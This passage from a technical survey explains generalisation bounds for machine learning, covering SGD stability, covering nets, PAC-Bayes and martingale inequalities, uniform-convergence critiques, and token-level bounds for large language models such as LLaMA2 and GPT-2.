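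$$0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(\text{passes} - 1)\times\text{parameters}}{\text{unique tokens}} .$$

The penalty is about 0.003 for a 300-million-parameter model trained for four passes over 6 billion tokens, and about 0.031 with only 600 million unique tokens.

Repetition can also do harm. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same data, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss. With the dataset fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Replaying each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Overfitting in these experiments usually builds up over several passes, without the jump after the first pass that the convex construction produces.

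Fine-tuning can tolerate more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating long worked solutions substantially improves performance on later tasks. Even when repetition helps, the training log is no longer a fair estimate, and the experiments above used held-out text to measure the benefits.

### Algorithmic stability

Without a fresh example, we can use algorithmic stability to compare the actual run with a hypothetical run that never used a given training example. An algorithm is uniformly $\gamma$-stable if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any data point by at most $\gamma$.

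*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that the expected generalisation gap is then at most $\gamma$. If we replace the training example $z_i$ with a fresh one and retrain, the new model has never seen $z_i$, so its expected loss on $z_i$ equals its expected population risk. By stability, the original model's expected loss on $z_i$ differs from this by at most $\gamma$. Both models have the same expected population risk, so averaging over all $i$ gives the result.

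For SGD, they compare two runs that use the same order and differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is not too large, a step on a shared example never moves the two models further apart. A step on the differing example adds at most $2\eta G$ to their distance, where $G$ bounds the length of the gradients. This happens once per pass, so after $K$ passes

$$\gamma \le 2G^2\eta K .$$

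With $G = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.01$ and two passes, $\gamma$ is at most 0.04.

This argument fails when the loss has kinks, because two nearby models can then have very different gradients, so even steps on shared examples can move them apart. The bound that Vansover-Hager and colleagues use for non-smooth losses has an additional term $2G^2\eta\sqrt T$, which is about 2.8 in this example. This term is already 2 after a single pass, although one-pass SGD works well, so stability cannot explain why the first pass succeeds on non-smooth problems.

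### From the expected gap to a single run

To get a high-probability bound, the classical argument of Bousquet and Elisseeff from 2002 multiplied $\gamma$ by $\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$. Bousquet and colleagues reduced the factor to $\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ in 2020 and asked whether the $\log n$ was necessary. In November 2026, *Algorithmic Stability I* by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) proved that it is not. For losses between 0 and $\Delta$ and $\delta \le 1/e$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

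$$|R(w) - \hat R(w)| \le c\left(\gamma\log\frac1\delta + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $w$ is the trained model and $c$ is a universal constant. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of a model fixed in advance. For $\gamma = 0.04$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the stability terms compare as follows, without their constants:

| Result | Stability term | Value |
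|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | $\gamma$ | 0.04 |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ | 8.6 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2020 | $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ | 1.7 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.18 |

The proof expresses the gap, up to an error of order $\gamma$, as an average of $n$ terms, one for each training example. Each term has mean zero given all the other examples, whereas a martingale difference has mean zero given only the earlier ones. Changing any other example changes a term by at most $2\gamma$. The 2020 proof handled this dependence by splitting the examples into blocks of doubling size, which added a factor of $\log n$ to the bound. The new proof treats all pairs of examples together. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also construct a stable algorithm whose gap is this large with probability at least $\delta$, so only the bound's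 constants can be improved.

With those large constants, the proof gives a stability term of about $380\gamma$ at $\delta = 0.01$. This term is below 0.1 only if $\gamma$ is less than about 0.0003. For two passes with $G = 1$, that requires a step size below 0.00007.

The theorem also assumes independent examples from one distribution, bounded losses and a deterministic algorithm that is stable for every dataset. SGD is deterministic once the order of the examples is fixed, and the bound $2G^2\eta K$ holds for every order. The theorem therefore covers a single multi-pass run on a smooth convex loss.

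When stability holds only in mean square over the algorithm's random choices, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the root-mean-square gap over those choices. Up to 1% of runs may still have a gap ten times that size. To guard against such runs, Yuan and Li, in *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, train several models on part of the data with different random choices and keep the one whose training and held-out losses are closest. The number of models grows only like $\log(1/\delta)$.

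### Long runs and deep networks

The bound $2G^2\eta K$ grows with every pass, but *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) controls the risk in long runs by reducing the step size in proportion to the number of passes. On smooth convex losses, this keeps the excess risk of order $\sqrt{R(w^*)/n}$ for arbitrarily many passes, where $w^*$ is the best model. The rate improves to $1/n$ when $R(w^*)$ is below $1/n$.

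Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2024), in *Convex SGD*, keep the usual step sizes and do not use a stability argument. They compare the training set with one in which every example is new. For smooth convex losses on a bounded region, the expected gap is at most the remaining optimisation error plus a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This limit stays bounded however long training continues, but it is useful only when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. They also prove that some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable.

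For non-convex losses, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues requires small enough steps, and the number of steps can grow only slightly faster than $n$. Nobody has a usable value of $\gamma$ for a large neural network. Retraining with one example replaced can give a lower bound on $\gamma$, but an upper bound would have to hold for every possible dataset and every test point.

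## Guarantees for every model at once: union bounds and covering nets

Covering the class allows any number of passes over the data and does not require a stability bound, which nobody has for large networks.

A covering net loosens the bound considerably, so it makes sense only where no tighter method works. A single model tested on held-out data needs no union bound, and neither does the average risk of a one-pass run. Choosing the best of 100 saved checkpoints on held-out data takes a union bound over 100 models, which adds only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to $\log(1/\delta)$. A net becomes necessary when we judge the final model by its loss on its training data, or when an analyst may pick any model at all after looking at the data. The chosen model could then be any of infinitely many points in parameter space, and a union bound that gives each point the same failure probability would sum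 to infinity.

### From one model to all of them

Fix a model $w$ before the data arrive and run it unchanged over $n$ examples. The terms $D_t(w) = R(w) - \ell(w,z_t)$ are martingale differences that never exceed $\Delta$. (For a dependent stream, the expected loss on $z_t$ given the past takes the place of $R(w)$.) If the conditional variance is at most $\sigma^2$, the two-term form of Freedman's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

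$$R(w) - \hat R(w) < \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\Delta\log(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Now suppose the $d$ parameters always stay in a ball of radius $r$. We can build a covering net by picking points in the ball one after another, each more than $\varepsilon$ away from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every model is then within $\varepsilon$ of some chosen point. The balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the chosen points do not overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius $r + \varepsilon/2$. Comparing volumes shows that the net has at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^d$ points, which is at most $(3r/\varepsilon)^d$ when $\varepsilon \le r$.

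We apply Freedman's inequality to each net point with an equal share of $\delta$. By the union bound, the bounds all hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the $\log(1/\delta)$ term in each bound grows to $d\ln(3r/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)$.

It remains to get from the net to the trained model. If no gradient is longer than $G$, moving the parameters by $\varepsilon$ changes the loss on any example by at most $G\varepsilon$. The population risk and the empirical risk therefore each change by at most $G\varepsilon$, and for every $w$ in the ball

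$$R(w) - \hat R(w) < 2G\varepsilon + \sqrt{2\sigma^2C} + \frac{\Delta C}{3}, \qquad C = \frac{d\ln(3r/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A finer net reduces the first term and increases the other two. For example, suppose a spam filter has 50 parameters and 100,000 training emails, with $r = 10$, $G = \Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. We use a smoothed version of its error rate because the plain error rate jumps when a tiny change in the parameters flips a decision. The last two columns give the total bound on the gap.

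| $\varepsilon$ | Log of net size | $2G\varepsilon$ | Range only | Freedman, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 285 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.209 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 515 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 631 | 0.0002 | 0.057 | 0.014 |

Once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, its exact value has little effect on the bound, which depends only on the logarithm of the net size. For the same reason, a poor estimate of $G$ has little effect for a small model, but the effect grows with the number of parameters. If $G$ is a thousand times larger, the net has to be a thousand times finer, which adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats per parameter to that logarithm.

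The union bound adds a term proportional to the dimension of the set of models that training could return, which can be lower than the number of parameters. Leroux and colleagues quote a bound by Simsekli and colleagues that replaces $d$ with the Minkowski dimension, the rate at which the log of the net size grows as the net gets finer. If a run can change only a million of a model's billion parameters, this dimension is at most a million.

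### Each model has its own variance

The last column of the table assumes that every model in the net has a variance of at most 0.01, but the net also contains filters that are wrong half the time, with a variance of up to 1/4. If we set $\sigma^2 = 1/4$ to cover them, the main term becomes $\sqrt{C/2}$, which is exactly the range-only bound. Freedman's linear term is then added to it, so using the variance no longer helps.

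The remedy is to give each net point a bound that depends on its own variance. Peeling and the forecasting bound both do this, with a union bound over net points and grid values together. Both methods loosened the bound a fair amount for a single model, but here they loosen it very little, because the 14-value grid adds only $\ln 14 = 2.6$ to a logarithm that is already 515. For a filter with a 1% error rate and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the forecasting bound gives a total of about 0.016, compared with 0.014 in the table.

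The bound uses the variance of the neighbouring net point, not that of the trained model. The losses of the two models differ by at most $G\varepsilon$ on every example, so their standard deviations also differ by at most $G\varepsilon$. Alternatively, one can round the trained model to the net point and deploy the rounded version. The bound then applies directly to the deployed model, without needing $G$.

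### A covering lemma from 2025

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use nets to study how often the true distribution gives a response to a prompt at least $k$ times the probability that a language model gives it. When this is rare, sampling on the order of $k$ answers from the model is likely to produce a good one. Their model is chosen to maximise the likelihood of the training data, so they need a guarantee that holds for every model in the class.

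Their covering lemma concerns a class of functions $f$ and independent examples. Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the size of a net in which every $f$ has a neighbour that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i) \le n\log\mathbb E\,e^{f(z)} + \log\frac1\delta + \min_{\varepsilon}\big\{\log N(\varepsilon) + 2n\varepsilon\big\}.$$

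The proof has the same steps as before. For each net point $f_j$, we subtract $\log\mathbb E\,e^{f_j(z)}$ from each term. The exponential of the resulting sum has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no such sum exceeds $\log(N(\varepsilon)/\delta)$. Replacing $f$ with its neighbour in the net changes each example's term by at most $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of the expected value by at most another $\varepsilon$.

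The second step uses Freedman's inequality to bound the number of training examples where a model falls short by the factor $k$. The failure indicator's variance is no larger than its mean, so part of the variance term can be absorbed into the mean, as in the interpolation argument for SGD. This handles every model's variance without peeling. For all models at once, the observed failure rate is at least half the true rate, up to an error of order $(\log N + \log(1/\delta))/n$.

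This step can use a very coarse net. If two models' log-probabilities differ by at most $\alpha$, the ratios differ by at most a factor of $e^\alpha$, so the proof can set $\alpha$ to a quarter of $\ln k$. For $k = 10{,}000$ that is 2.3 nats per response. The proof still needs a fine net for the likelihoods themselves, but that net's contribution to the final bound is divided by $\ln k$. Chen and colleagues assume that some model in the class equals the true distribution, and they prove that, in general, neither net can be omitted.

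Independence simplifies arguments of this kind but is not necessary. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for data that an algorithm collects step by step. The proof uses a supermartingale in place of the product of independent factors, and the bound holds after every step.

### A billion parameters

For large models, $\log(1/\delta)$ is negligible, so $C$ is the number of nats per parameter divided by the number of training examples per parameter. If we count each token as a step, a language model with $10^9$ parameters and $2\times10^{10}$ training tokens has 20 examples per parameter, so $C = 0.5$ at 10 nats per parameter. The bound then covers only the token-wise risk. Ten nats per parameter correspond to $\varepsilon \approx r/7{,}300$, so $2G\varepsilon$ stays below 0.1 nats only if $Gr$ is below about 370.

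When $C = 1/2$ and the loss range is $\Delta = 11$ nats, the range-only bound on the gap is $\Delta\sqrt{C/2} = 5.5$ nats. The linear term of the forecasting bound, $\Delta C$, is also 5.5 nats, and the variance term adds to it. The linear term is smaller than the range-only bound only when $C < 1/2$. The table uses the closed formula $\Delta C + 2\sqrt{\hat VC}$ and assumes that the losses deviate from their forecasts by 1 nat (root mean square).

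| $C$ | Nats per parameter | Range only | $\Delta C$ | With variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

If the true variances were known, the linear term would be $\Delta C/3$, or 1.8 nats at $C = 0.5$, and it would stay below the range-only bound up to $C = 4.5$. But they are unknown, so a bound computed from the losses alone has to allow for a large loss that has not yet occurred. At $C = 0.5$, this could be a loss of 11 nats with probability 0.39, so the bound for a single net point cannot be below 4.3 nats. Lowering this limit requires a smaller $C$.

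### Shorter descriptions

The weighted union bound can reduce $C$ by giving model $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$ of the failure probability instead of an equal one. Any weights that add up to at most 1 will do, and a compression scheme supplies them. Suppose that it encodes each model as a string of bits, and that no model's string is the beginning of another's. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers $e^{-L(h)}$ then add up to at most 1, where $L(h)$ is the length of the string in nats (bits times $\ln 2$). Finzi and colleagues combine these weights with their martingale inequality, which gives

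$$C = \frac{L(h) + \log(|K|/\delta)}{n}$$

for a grid of $|K|$ values.

At 10 nats per parameter, the billion-parameter model takes up 1.8 gigabytes. If a compressor shrinks it to 0.25 gigabytes, $C$ falls from 0.5 to 0.07, the range-only bound falls from 5.5 to 2.1 nats, and the linear term falls to 0.76. The bounds now depend on the size of the compressed file, and the number of parameters no longer appears in them.

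We must fix the compressor before seeing the training data, because otherwise it could assign a one-bit string to whatever model training produced. We can still pick the best of 1,000 compressors listed in advance, which adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats to a description of more than a billion nats. Compression can also change the model, but then the guarantee applies to the changed model, whose training loss may be higher.

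### PAC-Bayes for martingales

A compressed file still specifies one exact model, even if thousands of nearby models would do as well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take advantage of this slack. They use a prior distribution $\pi$ over models, fixed before the data arrive, and bound the average gap over a posterior distribution $\rho$, which may depend on the data in any way. The bound grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, which measures how much $\rho$ differs from $\pi$.

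Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, extended these bounds from independent data to martingales. Their starting point is an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for every function $\Phi$ of the model and every $\rho$:

$$\mathbb E_\rho[\Phi] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln\mathbb E_\pi\big[e^\Phi\big].$$

For $\Phi$ they take the exponent of a Freedman-type supermartingale, $\lambda S_n(w) - (e-2)\lambda^2V_n(w)$ with $0 < \lambda \le 1/b$. For each fixed $w$, the exponential of this has mean at most 1, so its average over the prior does too. One application of Markov's inequality then covers every posterior at once, with no net and no union bound over models. If the differences lie between $-b$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$,

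$$\big|\mathbb E_\rho[S_n]\big| \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(2/\delta)}{\lambda} + (e-2)\,\lambda\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_n].$$

The variance term is an average over the posterior, so bad models elsewhere in the class don't affect it. The best $\lambda$ again depends on the outcome, so Seldin and colleagues take a union bound over a geometric grid of values of $\lambda$.

For example, suppose that the prior for each parameter is a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ around its initial value, and that training moves each parameter by $s/2$. A normal posterior with standard deviation $s/100$ around the trained value has a KL divergence from the prior of 4.2 nats per parameter. But if adding noise of size $s/2$ to 90% of the parameters doesn't increase the loss much, their posteriors can have standard deviation $s/2$ instead. The divergence for each of those parameters is then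 only 0.44 nats, and the average over all parameters falls to 0.8. With 20 tokens per parameter, this makes $C$ 0.04.

If the posterior puts all its probability on one model $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, which recovers the weighted union bound. With a continuous prior, that divergence is infinite, so the usual guarantee is for a randomised model that draws new parameters for each prediction. Leroux and colleagues describe a later variant by Rivasplata and colleagues that covers a single draw, replacing the divergence with the log of the ratio of posterior to prior density at the drawn model. Neither version covers the trained weights without the added noise.

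The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists several extensions. One covers martingales with unbounded differences, and another, by Chugg and colleagues, is a general framework for bounds that hold at every step. The time-uniform versions use the method of mixtures, but average over the prior on models instead of over values of $\lambda$.

### Why symmetrisation fails for dependent data

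A net in parameter space works for any data, dependent or not, provided that the loss changes gradually with the parameters. For independent data, the classical theory does not need that condition. For example, suppose each rule flags a number $z$ between 0 and 1 if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on a given set of $n$ different numbers they produce only $n+1$ different patterns of flags, so the theory takes a union bound over the patterns.

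The patterns depend on the data, so we first use a step called symmetrisation. We imagine a second sample of the same size and compare the two averages, instead of comparing one average with its expected value. Exchanging the $t$-th example of one sample with the $t$-th of the other does not change the joint distribution of the two samples. We can therefore fix all $2n$ numbers, toss a coin to decide each exchange, and count patterns on the fixed numbers.

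With dependent data, this argument fails at the exchange step. The example $z_{t+1}$ was drawn given $z_t$, so a different $z_t$ would have changed the distribution of the later examples, and there is no fixed set of numbers over which to do the counting.

Rakhlin and Sridharan, in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, give an example in which the conclusion fails as well as the proof. A walk starts at 0. At step $t$, a fair coin toss adds $2^{-t}$ to the position if it lands heads and leaves the position unchanged if it lands tails. Let $z_t$ be the position after step $t$, and let the threshold $\theta$ be the final position. After tails, $z_t$ is not above $\theta$, but heads would have put it above $\theta$. The conditional probability of a flag was 1/2 and no flag occurred, so the step contributes 1/2 to the sum of the martingale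 differences. After heads, neither possible position is above $\theta$, so the step contributes 0.

The average deviation is therefore close to 1/4, however long the sequence is. (Rakhlin and Sridharan state 1/2, but the conclusion is the same.) For a million independent draws, the largest deviation over all thresholds would be around 0.001. Freedman's inequality holds for each fixed threshold in this example, but no finite set of thresholds can represent all of them.

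In *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013) replace the fixed numbers with a binary tree. Each node holds an example, and the coin toss at that node decides which example comes next. A sequential cover is a set of trees of real numbers such that, for every function in the class and every path, some tree matches the function's values along that path. The matching tree can differ from path to path, which can make the cover very small. For example, if each of $2^{n-1}$ functions equals 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, two trees cover them all, one with 0 at every node and one with 1 at the leaves only.

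For functions between $-1$ and 1, let $N(\alpha)$ be the size of the smallest cover that matches to within an average error of $\alpha$ along each path, for the worst tree. The expected largest average deviation over the class is then at most twice

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\alpha)}{n}}.$$

For yes-or-no classifiers, the deviations vanish for every data source exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the depth of the deepest tree on which the class can produce every sequence of answers. It is infinite for thresholds, because the coin-tossing process is a binary search that can go on forever. With only $2^{32}$ possible thresholds, the dimension is 32, because the search can halve the set of thresholds only 32 times.

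Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, use the same quantities to characterise when some online algorithm can have vanishing average regret on arbitrary sequences in supervised learning. On worst-case data, these quantities therefore limit both covering the class and following the training path.

Most data are not worst-case. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018) defines an expected sequential covering number for a given data source, which equals the classical covering number when the data are independent. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) measures the information in the losses that actually occur instead of using a worst-case tree.

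### Nets at several scales

A single net is wasteful in another way. The union bound charges for the finest net while using the full range of the loss, although neighbouring models have nearly equal losses. Chaining uses a sequence of finer and finer nets and writes the trained model's loss as a coarse approximation plus a series of corrections. The later corrections come from larger nets, but their range is small, so each needs only a small allowance. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) traces the resulting integral to Dudley in 1973. For sequential covers, with errors now measured by their root mean square, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that one can replace the last formula by

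$$\min_\alpha\left\{4\alpha + \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du\right\}.$$

For a class with $d$ parameters and $\log N(u) = d\ln(3/u)$, chaining removes the logarithm and gives a bound of about $17\sqrt{d/n}$. A single net with $\alpha = 0.001$ gives $4.0\sqrt{d/n}$ plus 0.001. Because of the constant 12, chaining would give a smaller bound here only if the single net had to be finer than about $10^{-62}$.

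Chaining is more useful for classes whose nets grow faster. If $\log N(u) = 1/u$, a single net gives a bound of order $n^{-1/3}$, while chaining gives one of order $n^{-1/2}$. With the constants included, both bounds are about 0.024 at a million examples. At 100 million, the single-net bound is 0.0051 and the chaining bound is 0.0024.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's objection

All these refinements shrink the set of models or count its members more cleverly. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that in some cases no amount of shrinking helps. Uniform convergence means that the gap is small for every model in a class at once. They consider the smallest useful class, which contains only the models the algorithm produces on typical datasets.

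Their main example is a linear classifier trained on $m$ examples. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and $D$ coordinates of noise with a total squared length of about 32. The algorithm starts at zero and takes one gradient step per example. Its final score for a new input is 4 in the direction of the correct label, plus noise with standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, the standard deviation is about 1, so the error rate is around 0.004%.

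Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input. The memorised noise, which had added about 32 to each example's score, now subtracts about 32. This leaves a score of about $-28$, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may ignore a fraction $\delta$ of all datasets, but they must be the same datasets for every model. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, that isn't enough to remove one dataset from nearly every such pair. The bound must therefore cover some dataset on which a model with almost no population risk has an empirical risk of 1. This makes the uniform bound on the gap nearly 1, even though every model in the class has low population risk.

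They also trained two-layer networks with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, with $m$ training examples and batches of one example, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, while published bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least like $m^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data made the error 2.7 times smaller and the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

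Nagarajan and Kolter prove their theorem only for particular data distributions and algorithms. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Some later accounts suggest a broader scope. Leroux and colleagues write that the theorem makes every uniform bound over a fixed set vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise, but all the models in Nagarajan and Kolter's class generalise well.

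The theorem also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. In the linear example, the gap is large only because the empirical risk is far above the population risk, which is harmless. The one-sided gap $R(w) - \hat R(w)$ cannot exceed the tiny population risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques bound both sides. They also show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated for one side, are nearly vacuous in their settings. The proof in *The Coverage Principle*, however, depends on bounding only one side.

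Following the path still works in the linear example because the algorithm makes a single pass. After the first hundred or so examples, the classifier's score on the next example, computed before each update, is mostly signal. The classifier makes about 32 mistakes in 1,000 examples, so the range-only bound on the martingale certifies an average error rate below about 8%.

Several replies keep uniform convergence but apply it to a model other than the trained one. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model with a surrogate that is easier to cover. The gap of the trained model is the gap of the surrogate, plus the difference between their population risks, plus the difference between their empirical risks. For linear regression with more parameters than examples, the surrogate is the model the same algorithm would have found from noiseless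 labels. They prove that no class containing the trained model with high probability has a small uniform bound, but that a class containing the surrogate does. A later correction added a missing assumption on the data. They bound the two risk differences by separate arguments, so only part of the result comes from uniform convergence. Their regression bound is also for the expected risk, not for a single run.

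Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study a similar regression problem. They agree that no uniform bound on the difference between training and population risk can show that the trained model approaches the best possible risk. But a uniform bound on the population risk of only the models with zero training error and small weights does show this. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this approach to other ways of measuring the size of the weights. The approach doesn't apply to language models, whose training loss stays well above zero because the next word is rarely certain.

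## Bounds for language models that treat tokens as steps

A language model's training set contains far fewer independent examples than tokens, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. Suppose a model with a billion parameters trains on 20 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Even at one bit per parameter, the complexity per document is about 35. With losses between 0 and 11 nats, the range-only bound on the gap is 46 nats per token, which is useless. If every token counts as a step, the complexity is 1,000 times smaller and the bound falls to 1.4 nats.

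Researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds by counting documents, but only for models compressed so heavily that their text was ungrammatical. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues describe this problem in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* and count tokens instead.

### A fixed model and a stream of tokens

As with the covering nets of the previous section, the construction fixes a model $h$ in advance and runs it unchanged along the data. The data here are a stream of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, made of independently drawn documents joined by end-of-text markers. The model's loss on token $t$ is

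$$\ell_t(h) = -\ln p_h(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the preceding tokens. The difference

$$D_t(h) = \mathbb E\big[\ell_t(h) \mid x_{<t}\big] - \ell_t(h)$$

is a martingale difference. The expected value is over the true distribution of the next token, which nobody knows.

The weighted union bound extends the result to the model that training produces. If the model's description takes $L(h)$ bits, the complexity per token is

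$$C = \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

plus a negligible term for any grid of free parameters.

The sum of the $D_t(h)$ compares the training loss with the token-wise risk

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb E\big[\ell_t(h) \mid x_{<t}\big],$$

which redraws each next token but keeps every context from the training set. A low token-wise risk doesn't guarantee a low loss on new documents. For example, a program could store a filter that recognises the 20 million training documents from their first 50 tokens. If the filter may wrongly accept one new document in 1,000, it needs only about 10 bits per document. The program could run a good language model on the documents it recognises and guess at random on the rest. Its training loss and token-wise risk would be those of the good model, but on nearly all new documents it would be useless after the first 50 tokens.

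The filter adds only 0.007 to the complexity per token, which raises the tightest bounds in this section by about 0.1 nats. But it adds 7 nats to the complexity per document, so a document-level bound penalises it heavily. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce such a program, but a token-level theorem can't rule it out.

In some applications, the training contexts are the ones that matter. Biologists who design antibodies often start from known sequences and look for promising mutations. Lotfi and colleagues trained models on antibody sequences with a vocabulary of 29 tokens. They obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per token for a model with 94 million parameters, compared with 4.86 bits for random guessing. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

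### The first token-level bounds

Lotfi and colleagues applied Azuma's inequality to this martingale. Their theorem bounds the token-wise risk by the training loss plus $\hat\Delta\sqrt{C/2}$, where the loss on token $t$ lies in an interval of length $\Delta_t$ and $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of these lengths.

They evaluated the bound for LLaMA2, a family of openly available language models, using published versions that store each weight in 2 bits. The data were the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber dataset. The theorem covers every model of a given compressed size, so it applies even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what LLaMA2 was trained on. The last column of the table gives the part of the error bound that comes from the model's size, assuming each parameter takes exactly 2 bits.

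| Model | Bound on loss, bits per token | Bound on error rate | Part due to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% | 6.4 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% | 8.7 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% | 20.1 points |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | |

Here an error means that the token the model ranked most likely was not the actual next token. All the bounds are far better than random guessing, but they are loosest for the largest model. Larger models predict better, and without the penalty for model size the error figures fall from 41% to 38% as the models grow. But the penalty grows faster than the predictions improve, because the amount of data stays fixed and the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 170 for the smallest model to 17 for the largest.

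A bound of several bits per token might only reflect simple facts such as word frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, a collection of 9 billion tokens, by computing the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of counts for the last $k$ tokens. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four tokens, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits. A quantised GPT-2 model had a bound of 7.9 bits with four tokens of context and 7.6 bits with 1,024. Most of its improvement over the best chain therefore came from a few tokens of context, though a table of counts could not have achieved the same improvement.

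They also argue that a model's token-wise risk is related to its performance elsewhere. The next token is often hard to predict, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't achieve a low token-wise risk just by memorising the continuation it saw. To test this, they estimated the token-wise risk of GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, drawing the new tokens from LLaMA2-7B in place of the unknown true distribution. The estimates had a correlation of 97.9% with the models' average accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with their average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on other texts.

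These correlations are weak evidence that the bounds are predictive. They come from four models of one family, and almost any measure that improves with size would give a high correlation across them. They also concern the token-wise risk, not the bound on it. For the three smaller GPT-2 models, the bounds on OpenWebText rise from 7.6 to 8.5 to 10.5 bits while accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage improves from 46% to 60%, so ranking the models by their bounds would reverse their order by accuracy.

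The theorem also has a small gap. Log loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing, and in some experiments the model sets the proportion for each context. The interval lengths $\Delta_t$ then depend on the text, which makes $\hat\Delta$ random, but Azuma's inequality requires a total fixed in advance. The section on Freedman's proof gives an example of what can go wrong, in which a coin sets the step size. A grid over the free parameter $\lambda$ closes the gap, and the term it adds to the bound is negligible next to a description of billions of bits.

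### The theorem with a variance term

Finzi and colleagues replaced Azuma's inequality with the forecasting bound described earlier, using the model's own expected loss as the forecast for each token. Their theorem concerns a model that has been through two changes. Quantisation rounds the $N$ trained parameters to $k$ bits each, so that $L(h) = kN$. Prediction smoothing then mixes the quantised model's predictions $p$ with uniform guessing over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

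$$p_s = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

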